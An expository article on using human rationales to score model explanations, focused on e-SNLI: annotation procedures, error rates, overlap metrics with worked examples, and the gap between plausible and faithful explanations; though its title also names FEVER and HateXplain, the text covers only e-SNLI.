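# Human rationales as the standard for judging model explanations: e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain compared

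## Human rationales and what agreement with them measures

A human rationale is whatever a person marked or wrote to justify a label on a text. A person might underline a phrase to justify labeling a film review "positive", or cite a sentence or write out a reason to justify labeling a factual claim "refuted". Researchers have gathered rationales for hundreds of thousands of texts, and they often grade a model's explanation by how closely it resembles the human one. Much of this material comes from three datasets: e-SNLI (pairs of sentences), FEVER (factual claims checked against Wikipedia) and HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts).

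Suppose a one-line film review reads "The plot drags, but both leads are funny and warm throughout" and is labeled positive. A person asked for the reason highlights five words, "leads are funny and warm". A classifier (a model that assigns labels) also predicts positive, and an attribution method then scores each word for its importance to that prediction. One such method, LIME, varies the text many times, measures how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the changes. Say the five top-scoring words are "but both leads are funny". The person's highlight serves as the reference, the model's highlight shares three words with it, and a formula turns the overlap into a score. Calculating the score is easier than working out what a high or low one means about the model.

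### From teaching aid to answer key

The first human rationales were collected to help classifiers learn from fewer labelled examples, not to grade explanations. A single label on a long review doesn't show which words were responsible for it, but highlighted phrases give a hint. For *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), one of the three researchers highlighted phrases that supported the known label in 1,800 film reviews. They then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained a support vector machine, a classifier that adds up word weights, to favour the correct label more strongly for the original than for the copies. If x is the original, v a copy, w the weights and y the label (+1 or −1), the added requirement is y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ, where μ is a chosen margin. The training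 procedure allows some violations but penalises them. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

The guidelines suited that purpose. They asked annotators to mark enough phrases to support the label convincingly, but not to look for every one. On a smaller sample, four annotators averaged between 5 and 11 phrases per review. Incomplete rationales still help when training a model, but when they are used to score one, the model loses points whenever it picks a good phrase that the annotator skipped.

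The role of human rationales changed when models began to select their own. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two components together: a generator that picks a few words from the text, and an encoder that must predict the label from those words alone. Penalties kept the selection short and the words contiguous. The model saw no human rationales in training, so the researchers could use human annotations to check it afterwards. They took 994 beer reviews in which annotators had already marked which aspect of the beer (appearance, smell, palate and so on) each sentence described, and measured the percentage of selected words that fell in sentences about the right aspect. For appearance, it was 96.3%, compared with 80.6% for a baseline built on attention weights, which a network uses to combine its input words.

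Those annotators had recorded what each sentence was about but had not been asked why the reviewer gave four stars, so their annotations were a proxy for rationales. Lei and colleagues acknowledged that what counts as a rationale can be ambiguous and said they chose tasks where the ambiguity was small. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (2022) describes the beer reviews as widely used for scoring rationale extraction and uses them the same way.

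*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) then brought seven datasets with human rationales, including FEVER and e-SNLI, under one set of scores. Later work reused these scores. For example, *REFER* (2023) used two of them on e-SNLI and a set of commonsense questions. A survey of the field, *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), found 65 datasets with human explanations of text or image tasks and listed three uses for them: evaluation, improving classifiers, and training models to produce explanations.

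### Words, sentences and written reasons

The form of a rationale limits what a comparison with it can measure. A highlight is a set of words in the input, while FEVER's annotators selected whole sentences from Wikipedia. Wiegreffe and Marasović classify such evidence sentences as highlights, which is reasonable because the annotator is still selecting from a given text. But a sentence is a much coarser unit than a word, so a model can agree perfectly with a thirty-word reference sentence without the comparison showing which of those words the model needed.

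A written explanation is a sentence in the annotator's own words. In an e-SNLI item that Wiegreffe and Marasović reproduce, the first sentence describes a white race dog running on the track, and the second describes it running around his yard. The label is contradiction. The annotator explains that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, a fact that neither sentence contains. An annotator who could only highlight words could mark "track" and "yard", but the reader would have to infer that fact.

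This freedom makes written explanations awkward to score. Two people can give the same reason in different words, and their explanations don't mark positions in the input that could be compared. The overlap scores described below therefore apply to highlights, where they compare words, and to evidence sentences, where they compare whole sentences. DeYoung and colleagues included e-SNLI's highlights in their benchmark but left out its written explanations.

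### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Papers on explanation had often conflated the two. Agreement with a human rationale measures plausibility, and DeYoung and colleagues state that it does not establish whether the model relied on the words in the rationale.

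The film review shows that an explanation can match human highlights perfectly without identifying what the classifier relied on. Suppose the word "throughout" happened to appear almost only in praise in the training data, and the classifier learned to use only that word. A second program, trained on human highlights, is then added to mark the words a person would mark. On this review it marks "leads are funny and warm", which matches the reference exactly. None of those words affected the prediction, so the classifier still predicts positive when they are changed to "leads are dull and cold".

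If we next replace the second program with an attribution method that works properly, it marks "throughout". That has zero overlap with the human highlight, so the explanation gets the worst possible score on this measure, even though it is the one that would let a developer find the fault.

As a realistic example of the first case, Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a text generator trained on human-written explanations explains another model's decisions. Its explanations tend to be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that setting.

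Asking people to rate faithfulness directly doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve users' decisions also fails, as an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right moments and perform better, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Tests of faithfulness instead change the model's input. Two common ones are sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction holds up when the model sees only the rationale, and comprehensiveness, which measures how far it drops when the rationale is removed.

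A low agreement score is also hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, note that when an explanation looks odd, a person cannot tell whether the explanation method failed or the model is flawed. The human rationale may also be wrong or incomplete. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a review in which "great" appears more than once and the annotator marks only one occurrence. If the model used a different occurrence, both highlights are valid, but a comparison by position gives zero agreement when each highlight contains only that word.

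Agreement is still worth measuring once something else has established faithfulness. If the marked words did drive the prediction, a close match means the model used evidence a person would also cite, and a poor match is a reason to look for a shortcut like "throughout". DeYoung and colleagues treat generator-and-encoder models as faithful by construction, because the encoder, which makes the prediction, never sees the unselected words, and they report only agreement for these models. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of such arguments and want claims of built-in interpretability tested like any others. Even when the encoder sees only the selected words, knowing which words it received doesn't show how it used them.

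Researchers have kept plausibility as a criterion through several generations of models. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and made plausibility one of seven qualities a measure can address. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, assess explanation methods for language models by plausibility and faithfulness, and Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give each its own section. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (submitted July 2026), adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a user reach a goal, and uses a single FEVER claim to illustrate highlights, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Plausibility can also be measured by asking people, but comparison with human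 rationales is cheap and repeatable because the annotation is already paid for.

### When the model predicts another label

The human rationale justifies the correct label. Annotators typically either received the label with the text or chose it themselves and then explained it. This is a problem when the model predicts the wrong label, because its explanation is then compared with a justification for a different label.

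Suppose a classifier wrongly calls a film review negative, and the human rationale for the correct label is "leads are funny and warm". A sensible and faithful explanation of the prediction would be "plot drags", which scores zero against that rationale. An explanation that marked "leads are funny and warm" would score 1.0, even though the phrase makes no sense as a reason for calling the review negative. The measure can therefore give the worse explanation a higher score on wrong predictions, which are the ones a developer most needs to understand. Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines say that tests of faithfulness should not depend on correct labels supplied by people, because incorrect predictions need explaining just as much as correct ones.

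Two people can highlight the same words as evidence for opposite labels. Zaidan and colleagues had two annotators read the same reviews and choose the labels themselves. In four places, one annotator highlighted text as a reason for "positive" and the other highlighted part of the same text as a reason for "negative". One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A score based only on the position of the highlights would count these overlaps as agreement, even though the annotators were supporting opposite labels.

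One remedy is to score only the texts that the model labelled correctly. That removes the mismatch, but two models with different errors are then scored on different texts, and the weaker model's texts may well be easier. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest collecting explanations for labels other than the correct one. They propose this as extra training signal, but the same annotations would also provide a suitable comparison when the model's prediction is wrong. This would require much more annotation, and for some texts there may be no plausible argument for the wrong label.

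### Turning overlap into a number

DeYoung and colleagues rejected exact matching as too harsh because one extra word breaks the match, usually without changing the meaning. They replaced it with token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC, but did not claim these were necessarily the best measures.

Token F1 compares the model's highlights with a person's word by word (or token by token, since tokens can also be punctuation marks or pieces of words). Precision is the share of the model's marked words that the person also marked, recall is the share of the person's words that the model found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). In the film review, both highlights have five words and share three, so precision, recall and F1 all equal 3/5, or 0.6. Precision and recall can be less reliable when annotators marked only enough evidence to support the label, because low precision may come from good words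 they left out, and high recall covers only the part of the evidence they marked.

IOU F1 compares spans, which are unbroken runs of words. The IOU (intersection over union) of two spans is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in at least one of them. In the example that is 3/(5 + 5 − 3) = 3/7, about 0.43. A predicted span counts as a match if its IOU with some human span exceeds a threshold, here 0.5, so this one is a miss. Precision and recall are calculated from the number of matched spans, so with one span on each side IOU F1 can only be 0 or 1. If the model had marked "both leads are funny and", it would have shared four words with the human span, the IOU would have been 4/6, and the span would have counted as a complete match.

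| Model's highlight | Words shared with "leads are funny and warm" | Token F1 | IOU | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but both leads are funny | 3 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0 |
| both leads are funny and | 4 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 |
| leads are funny and warm | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows differ by the words "but" and "and". Both contain "funny" and miss "warm", so they are equally good as reasons for liking a film, yet one scores 0 and the other 1. For a single pair of spans, IOU = F1/(2 − F1), so the 0.5 IOU threshold corresponds to a token F1 of two thirds.

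When a rationale has several spans, token F1 and IOU F1 can differ widely. Suppose the person marks "funny" and "warm" as two separate spans and the model marks "funny and warm" as one, so they disagree only on the word "and". Token precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and token F1 is 0.8. But the model's span has an IOU of only 1/3 with each human span, which is too low to count as a match, so IOU F1 is 0.

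AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, suits attribution methods that score every word without selecting a subset. It measures how well a method ranks the human-marked words above the others. Suppose the method orders the review's words as follows, most important first: funny, warm, drags, leads, but, are, plot, both, and, throughout, the. The human-marked words are at ranks 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. Precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/6 and 5/9, and the mean of these values, called average precision, is 0.79. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) equates average precision with the area under the unsmoothed curve.

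How strong a score of 0.79 is depends on what a random ordering would score. That baseline is usually taken to be the share of items that are positive, which here is the share of words the person marked. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives the example of one positive for every ten negatives, where a random classifier scores 0.09. In the film review, the person marked 5 of the 11 words, so this rule gives a baseline of 0.45.

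In short texts the true chance level is higher. Bestgen lists all ten ways of ordering five items of which two are relevant, and the average score is 0.593, where the rule predicts 0.40. With four relevant items out of ten it is 0.529. For N words of which R are marked, the expected value works out to

(1/N) × [H + (R − 1)(N − H)/(N − 1)], where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

This formula reproduces both of his figures. H grows very slowly as texts get longer, so in a long text H/N is close to zero and the chance level is roughly R/N. In Bestgen's calculations, the discrepancy falls below 0.01 once there are 600 items. In a short text, a marked word ranked near the top by luck produces a very high precision, and there are few other words to offset it. The film review's real chance level is 0.56, which makes 0.79 much less impressive. The correction applies when researchers compute the score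 for each text and then average, and it means that raw AUPRC figures from a dataset of single sentences and a dataset of long documents can't be compared without a random baseline for each.

Token F1 also has a chance level, though people mention it less. If five words were drawn at random from the eleven in the review, 2.3 of them on average would also be in the human highlight. That gives an F1 of about 0.45, which is not far below the model's 0.6.

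People don't reproduce one another's highlights perfectly either, so dataset builders usually report how well their annotators agree. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement between two annotators exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could exceed chance. If they agree on 90% of words and chance would give 80%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.5. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that is calculated from disagreements and allows for missing annotations.

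## e-SNLI: written explanations and word highlights for sentence pairs

In e-SNLI, the same person highlighted words and wrote a reason, a combination that neither FEVER nor HateXplain has. The texts come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. The first sentence of each pair, the premise, is a photo caption. For each caption, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses: one that had to be true given the caption (entailment), one that could not be true (contradiction) and one that could be either true or false (neutral). The three labels are about equally common.

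SNLI labels sentence pairs but doesn't include reasons for the labels. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added reasons, partly because models were using shortcuts to get the labels right. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions, and an earlier model predicted the right label 67% of the time without being given the premise.

### Highlight first, then write

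For each pair, a paid worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. The worker highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, then wrote an explanation using them. Because workers were given the label, they were always justifying a decision someone else had made.

Workers were asked to focus on what was not obvious and to skip anything the two sentences had in common. For entailment, they had to justify every part of the hypothesis that did not appear in the premise, while for neutral and contradictory pairs one good reason was enough. Each explanation also had to make sense without the sentence pair, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women".

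Free text from crowd workers is hard to check, so the web form rejected some answers automatically. An explanation needed at least three tokens and could not be a copy of either sentence. It had to contain at least half of the highlighted words in their original spelling, because requiring all of them would have led people to write ungrammatical sentences. It also had to contain some words the worker had not highlighted, since a reason has to include how the highlighted words are connected.

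In one published example, the premise describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. A model is therefore trained on one person's explanation of each pair, but its own explanations can be compared with those of three people during testing.

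### A few prolific workers

According to the paper, 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each, with a standard deviation of 403. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the average as 86, with the same standard deviation. Only the smaller average fits the size of SNLI, since it implies a total of about 544,000 explanations, slightly fewer than the number of pairs in the dataset. An average of 860 would imply 5.4 million, more than nine for every pair.

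A standard deviation of 403 would mean the work was shared fairly evenly if the average were 860 explanations per worker, but with the corrected average of 86 it means the work was shared very unevenly, since nobody can write fewer than zero explanations. The mean of the squared counts is 86² + 403², or about 169,800. Dividing this by 86 shows that the worker behind a randomly chosen explanation wrote about 1,970 explanations on average. The work was as concentrated as if about 275 people had written the whole dataset in equal shares and the other 6,000 had written nothing.

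One person's habits of phrasing or highlighting may therefore appear in thousands of references, and a model trained on the dataset could score higher by reproducing those habits.

### How many of the references are wrong

To check quality, Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 random explanations by hand, from 0 to 1. An explanation that gave k of the n necessary arguments scored k/n. Workers repeatedly gave uninformative answers by pasting the two sentences into a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and these received no credit. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, searched the whole dataset for explanations within ten edits of one, and collected new explanations for the matches, which made up 11% of the dataset.

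The final error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% on entailment, 9.38% on contradiction and 7.26% on neutral pairs. If the sample had equal numbers of each label, the overall rate would be the average of the three, 12.06%. The overall rate could be 9.62% only if entailment pairs made up less than a fifth of the sample. The thesis repeats these rates in rounded form. An error rate near 12% seems more likely for the dataset as a whole.

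Entailment pairs were the hardest for two reasons. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often gave one argument where several were needed. Many hypotheses are also almost contained in their premises, so workers just restated them. According to the thesis, restatements are not strictly errors when there is nothing to explain, but they were still graded as errors.

Some copying remained even after the template search. Before training their system, *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) dropped every training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis, which left about 532,000 examples.

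Partial explanations cause the same scoring problem as incomplete highlights. If a label has three reasons and the worker wrote down only one, a model that gives all three loses points for the other two.

### Why word overlap fails as a score

The usual way to compare a generated explanation with a reference is BLEU, a measure from machine translation. It counts how many of the generated words also occur in a reference, and then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are the four proportions, then

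BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Some researchers report it on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100.

Deleting the word "not" from the explanation about the stick reverses its conclusion, but the altered version still gets a BLEU score of 82 out of 100 when the original is the reference. All ten remaining words occur in the reference, as do 8 of the 9 two-word sequences, 7 of the 8 three-word sequences and 6 of the 7 four-word sequences, and BLEU applies only a small penalty for length. "A person carrying something has full hands" is a good reason, but it scores 0 because it shares only two words with the reference and no sequence of two or more. Researchers pool the counts over thousands of texts, which evens out such extremes but doesn't make BLEU more sensitive to a "not".

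One of Camburu and colleagues' models generated a one-sentence explanation, about 20 words long, about firefighters coming out of a subway station. It was correct except that it described the firefighters as "putting out of" the station, and the researchers gave it a score of 0.

Each test pair has three human explanations, so Camburu and colleagues could also measure how well people do on BLEU. The third explanation scored 22.51 against the other two. A model that predicted a label and generated an explanation to go with it scored 22.40 against the same two, about the same as the human explanations.

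The researchers then read the model's output for the first 100 test pairs. The model labeled 80 of them correctly, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. With so few pairs, that figure could be off by about ten points in either direction, but it would still be far below the human level. The researchers concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on human grading instead.

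| Explanations | BLEU | Graded as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human (third explanation against the other two) | 22.51 | about 90%, from the sample of 1,000 |
| Model that predicts a label, then explains it | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Model that explains first, without attention | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Model that explains first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |

Among the three models, BLEU rises with the share of correct explanations. But it is unreliable for comparing models with people, because the best model scores five points higher than people do even though more than a third of its explanations are wrong. My best guess is that a trained model learns the dataset's most common phrasing, which is closer to the average reference than any one person's phrasing is.

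Abzianidze (2023) notes in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* that a source text limits what a good translation can look like, whereas the explanation for a sentence pair can be worded in many ways. Among the validation explanations, the longest average about 18 tokens and the shortest about 9. Because the wording varies so much, researchers tend to check a random sample of 50 to 100 explanations by hand, which is slow and hard for others to repeat.

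BLEU scores from different papers are not comparable. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, rescored the published output of one large model, WT5-11B, and got 29.01. Its developers had reported 33.7 using different scoring software. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports 32.70 for the newer E-BART, against 22.4 for the original e-SNLI model, but some of that gap may come from the scoring software. Taken at face value, 32.70 would mean that E-BART's explanations score ten points higher against the human references than another human's explanations do.

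### What people make of the explanations

Schuff and colleagues also tested whether people notice the differences that automatic scores measure. They showed crowd workers the output of seven models, along with e-SNLI's own labels and explanations, for 100 sentence pairs, half of which needed a lot of outside knowledge. Five workers judged whether each label was correct, whether the explanation was correct and grammatical, and whether the explanation included the common-sense knowledge the pair needed.

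The models' BLEU scores ranged from 18.84 to 29.01. The model with the highest BLEU score did not get significantly better ratings on any of the four questions than the model with the lowest. The same was true of BLEURT, a measure trained to imitate human judgements. Two pairs of models differed significantly on the correctness of explanations, but neither pair included the model with the best automatic scores.

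The human explanations ranked in the lower half on all four questions, although they were not significantly worse than any model's. Schuff and colleagues ask whether the models are superhuman or the references are noisy, and they suspect that e-SNLI can no longer separate strong models. In a study of 100 pairs, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the human and model explanations are equally good. But the result counts against treating the references as an upper limit, and it fits the error rates Camburu and colleagues found.

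Human ratings of explanations also depend on how the grades are combined. Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt the explain-first model with stronger components and had five people grade its explanations on 100 test pairs. The model labelled 77 pairs correctly. The graders judged 71.2 of its explanations correct on average, but all five accepted only 59. These counts are 92% and 77% of the number of correctly labelled pairs.

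### The label is in the wording

Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the explanations alone, without the sentence pairs. It recovered the correct label 96.83% of the time.

The label can often be inferred from the explanation alone because workers tended to use different forms for different labels. Neutral explanations often follow the form "X does not imply Y", while many contradiction explanations amount to "one cannot do X and Y at the same time". Some explanations fit more than one label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why a woman being in the park entails that a person is in the park and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". If workers had mostly written sentences like that, readers could not have inferred the label from the explanation.

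A second experiment seems at first to show the opposite. Camburu and colleagues trained two models on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to generate an explanation. On the first 100 test pairs, the first model got 66 labels right, and the second got 6.83 explanations right, counting partial credit. The researchers took this to mean that shortcuts are about ten times less useful for producing correct explanations than correct labels.

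Both results can be true because it is easy to infer a label from a reason but hard to produce a correct reason from a shortcut. The 6.83 figure also depended on people reading every explanation. A score based on shared words would be much higher. A model could guess "neutral" from the hypothesis, write "does not imply" in the usual place, and share several words with the reference explanation while naming the wrong things before and after that phrase.

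The wording also undermines a popular argument that explain-first models are faithful. In these models, one network writes the explanation and a second predicts the label from that explanation alone, so the label seems to be based on the explanation. Kumar and Talukdar object that the first network has to choose a label before it can write an explanation in the form that goes with it, and the second then only has to recognise the form. On this view, the explanation is still written after the decision and conveys the label to the second network.

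Kumar and Talukdar tested how much the content of explanations mattered in their own system, which writes three explanations for each pair, one for each possible label. A second network reads the pair together with these explanations and picks a label. When they replaced each explanation with a random one for the same label from a different pair, accuracy fell only from about 91.6% to between 88.1% and 89.6%.

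Kumar and Talukdar then retrained two versions of the system with extra examples that penalised mismatched explanations. These versions were about as accurate as the earlier ones before the swap, but their accuracy fell to 35.3% and 31.6% after it, roughly the level of guessing among three labels. So training can make a system depend on the content of its explanations, but training on e-SNLI does not ensure this. They add that other biases could remain after their fix.

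### Different highlighting rules for each label

Highlights avoid the problem of paraphrase, but e-SNLI's form applied different rules to the three labels.

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one word | optional, but encouraged |
| Contradiction | at least one word | at least one word |
| Neutral | no highlighting allowed | at least one word |

The ban on highlighting premise words in neutral pairs was meant to prevent a common mistake. A pair is neutral when the hypothesis adds something that the premise doesn't settle, but according to Camburu's thesis, workers tended to pick out details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis. Contradictions didn't need such a rule because they usually hold in both directions, and entailment didn't need one because people naturally say that a dog is an animal, not that an animal is a dog.

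The rule helped workers write better explanations, but it makes the highlights incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The worker explained: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." This explanation depends on four words, but the worker could not highlight "child" and "woman" because the form did not allow highlighting in the premise.

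Suppose the worker highlighted "mother" and "daughter", and an attribution method marks all four words named in the written explanation. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 2/4, so token F1 is 0.67. IOU F1 is also 0.67, because each marked word is a separate span. A method that marks only "mother" and "daughter" scores 1.0 on both measures. If a method ranks all the words and puts "child" and "woman" first, followed by "mother" and "daughter", the two highlighted words are at ranks 3 and 4. Average precision is then (1/3 + 2/4)/2, or 0.42, even though the top four words are the ones named in the worker's written explanation.

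The rule also favours the shortcut that worried Camburu and colleagues. If a classifier ignores the premise, a faithful explanation will highlight only words in the hypothesis. On neutral pairs, those are the only words that can count as correct, so a classifier that compares the two sentences loses precision for every premise word its explanation highlights. Scoring only the hypothesis words of neutral pairs would remove this penalty, and reporting results separately for the three labels would at least make it visible.

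The labels also differ in how much of the text people marked. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that highlights cover close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral ones. They describe the neutral pairs as a case of evidence through absence, because the premise lacks some information and people can't highlight missing words. This surely explains part of the gap, but some of it must come from the annotation form, which didn't let people highlight any of the premise in neutral pairs.

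An average pair has about 21 words, so 40% is roughly eight words and 16% roughly three. Suppose a method always marks five words, the dataset's average. If annotators marked three words in a neutral pair, the method's best possible token F1 is 0.75, which it gets by finding all three and adding two others. If they marked eight, its best is 0.77, which it gets by finding five of them. Even a method that ranked words perfectly by importance would therefore lose about a quarter of the score because it marks the wrong number of words.

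Chance levels also differ. The expected average precision for a 21-word pair, by the formula for a random ordering given earlier, is 0.46 with eight marked words and 0.26 with three. A score of 0.46 would therefore be no better than chance on the entailment pair but clearly better than chance on the neutral one, and an average over the whole test set would not show this difference.

Carton and colleagues list e-SNLI among the datasets whose rationales should be exhaustive, reasoning that the texts are short and workers were told to identify all relevant words. But the form made it impossible to mark all relevant words in neutral pairs. Workers also had little incentive to look for a second reason in contradictions, since one good reason was enough for a correct explanation.

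Even a complete highlight wouldn't show how the words relate to each other. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a method that extracts "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". The list doesn't show whether the model has learned that a woman is a person, learned that a person is a woman, or matched "woman" with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors". Abzianidze considers highlighted words part of an explanation but not an explanation in themselves. Camburu and colleagues originally introduced highlighting to improve the written explanations, and suggested only in their closing paragraph that the highlights could be used to train or evaluate attention and other attribution methods.

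### GPT-3 against the crowd in 2021

If the references are flawed, readers might sometimes prefer a model's explanation to the human one. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) tested this with a version of GPT-3, a language model with about 175 billion parameters, that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each of 250 SNLI pairs, they gave the model the correct label and 8 to 24 worked examples, and it wrote an explanation. Three crowd workers then chose between this explanation and the one from e-SNLI, shown side by side.

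The team ran the comparison twice, first with prompt examples from e-SNLI and then with better ones they wrote themselves.

| Examples in the prompt | Preferred e-SNLI | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations from e-SNLI | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Explanations by the researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

Better examples brought GPT-3's explanations from clearly worse than the human ones to nearly as good, which suggests that the crowd-written examples had lowered their quality. Agreement among raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.3 in the first comparison and 0.2 in the second. In separate ratings, GPT-3's explanations scored higher on grammar and generality, while the human ones added more new information, supported the label better and were more acceptable overall. Only 31.5% of GPT-3's explanations for these pairs were accepted by all three raters.

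With the better prompt, people judged GPT-3's explanation to be at least as good as the reference in half of their choices. Many of those explanations would receive lower scores under a metric based on similarity to the reference, only because they were different. These results are from 2021, and the share would presumably be higher today because current models are far more capable.

The study measured only plausibility. Wiegreffe and colleagues fixed the label in advance because people in pilot runs disliked explanations for labels they disagreed with. They also found that GPT-3 could write competitive explanations for the correct labels of pairs it had mislabeled.

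### Scoring newer models against e-SNLI

In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025), four language models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, generated explanations for 840 e-SNLI pairs. Their BLEU scores against the human explanations were between 0.029 and 0.051, or 2.9 to 5.1 on the scale used above. The 2018 model scored 22.40, although only 34.68% of its explanations were correct. Sampling and software account for some of the difference, but the 2018 model had also been trained on half a million explanations in the crowd's style, while the newer models were given at most four examples. Its higher score is therefore not good evidence that this small network explains better than GPT-4o mini.

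BERTScore compares word meanings as a neural network represents them, so it penalizes paraphrase less. But all the models scored between 0.872 and 0.885, a range too narrow to show much about which was better.

Dhaini and colleagues then gave the explanations to classifiers as extra input, to see whose helped more. Classifiers trained on the task were about 10 to 21 percentage points more accurate with human explanations than with the models' explanations, and the gap was 23 to 31 points for language models that received no such training. A good part of this advantage may come from leaked labels rather than better explanations. The researchers had told the models that wrote explanations not to reveal or hint at the label, but e-SNLI's workers had no such instruction, and their sentences give the label away 96.83% of the time. On a second dataset, of health claims with short evidence summaries,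 the models' explanations helped more than the human ones.

*GIER* (2025) uses e-SNLI to test whether a model's reasoning matches human reasoning. GPT-4.1 first labelled 1,000 pairs and got 827 right. The evaluation then focused on harder cases, using 75 pairs that the model had labelled wrongly and 25 that it had labelled correctly. For those 75, the human explanation supports a label that the model did not initially choose, so a mismatch between that explanation and the model's reasoning is as hard to interpret as in the film review with the wrong label.

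The highlights are still in use. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to label a text and then change as little of it as possible so that their own label would change. The model then labelled the edited text, and the edit counted as faithful if the label changed. For e-SNLI and for film reviews, the researchers also calculated what share of the edits fell on words that people had highlighted.

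Faithfulness and agreement with people both rose with model size, which had a correlation of 0.87 with the rate of successful flips and 0.78 with the share of edits on highlighted words. But a prompt that asked the model to name the key evidence before editing raised agreement with the human highlights and lowered the rate of successful flips. A developer who compared the prompts by agreement alone would have picked the one whose explanations were less faithful.

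### Doing without the crowd's answers

Some researchers have replaced the annotators with a language model. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025), the model receives the premise, the hypothesis and the label and highlights the relevant passages, a task based on what e-SNLI's workers did. This is cheap, and the prompt can apply the same rules to every label. But when an explanation matches these highlights, it shows that two models agree, not that people would find the explanation convincing.

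Other studies still use human judges but don't compare the explanations with a reference. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of models compressed to lower numerical precision, participants rated explanations for e-SNLI pairs from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness and coherence. This avoids penalizing a good explanation for unusual wording, but the ratings still measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

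A trained model can rate explanations in place of people. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, needed such a model because many of their 19 test datasets had no human explanations to compare with. They collected human ratings for 13 models and compared them with four automatic scores that use no reference explanation. The "Acceptability score", produced by a language model with 11 billion parameters, agreed best with the human ratings.

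The most demanding alternative tests whether the premise and the explanation together entail the hypothesis. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) calls an explanation that passes this test logically valid. A language model translates the premise, explanation and hypothesis into formal logic, and a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, looks for a derivation. If it finds none, the language model revises the explanation and the prover tries again.

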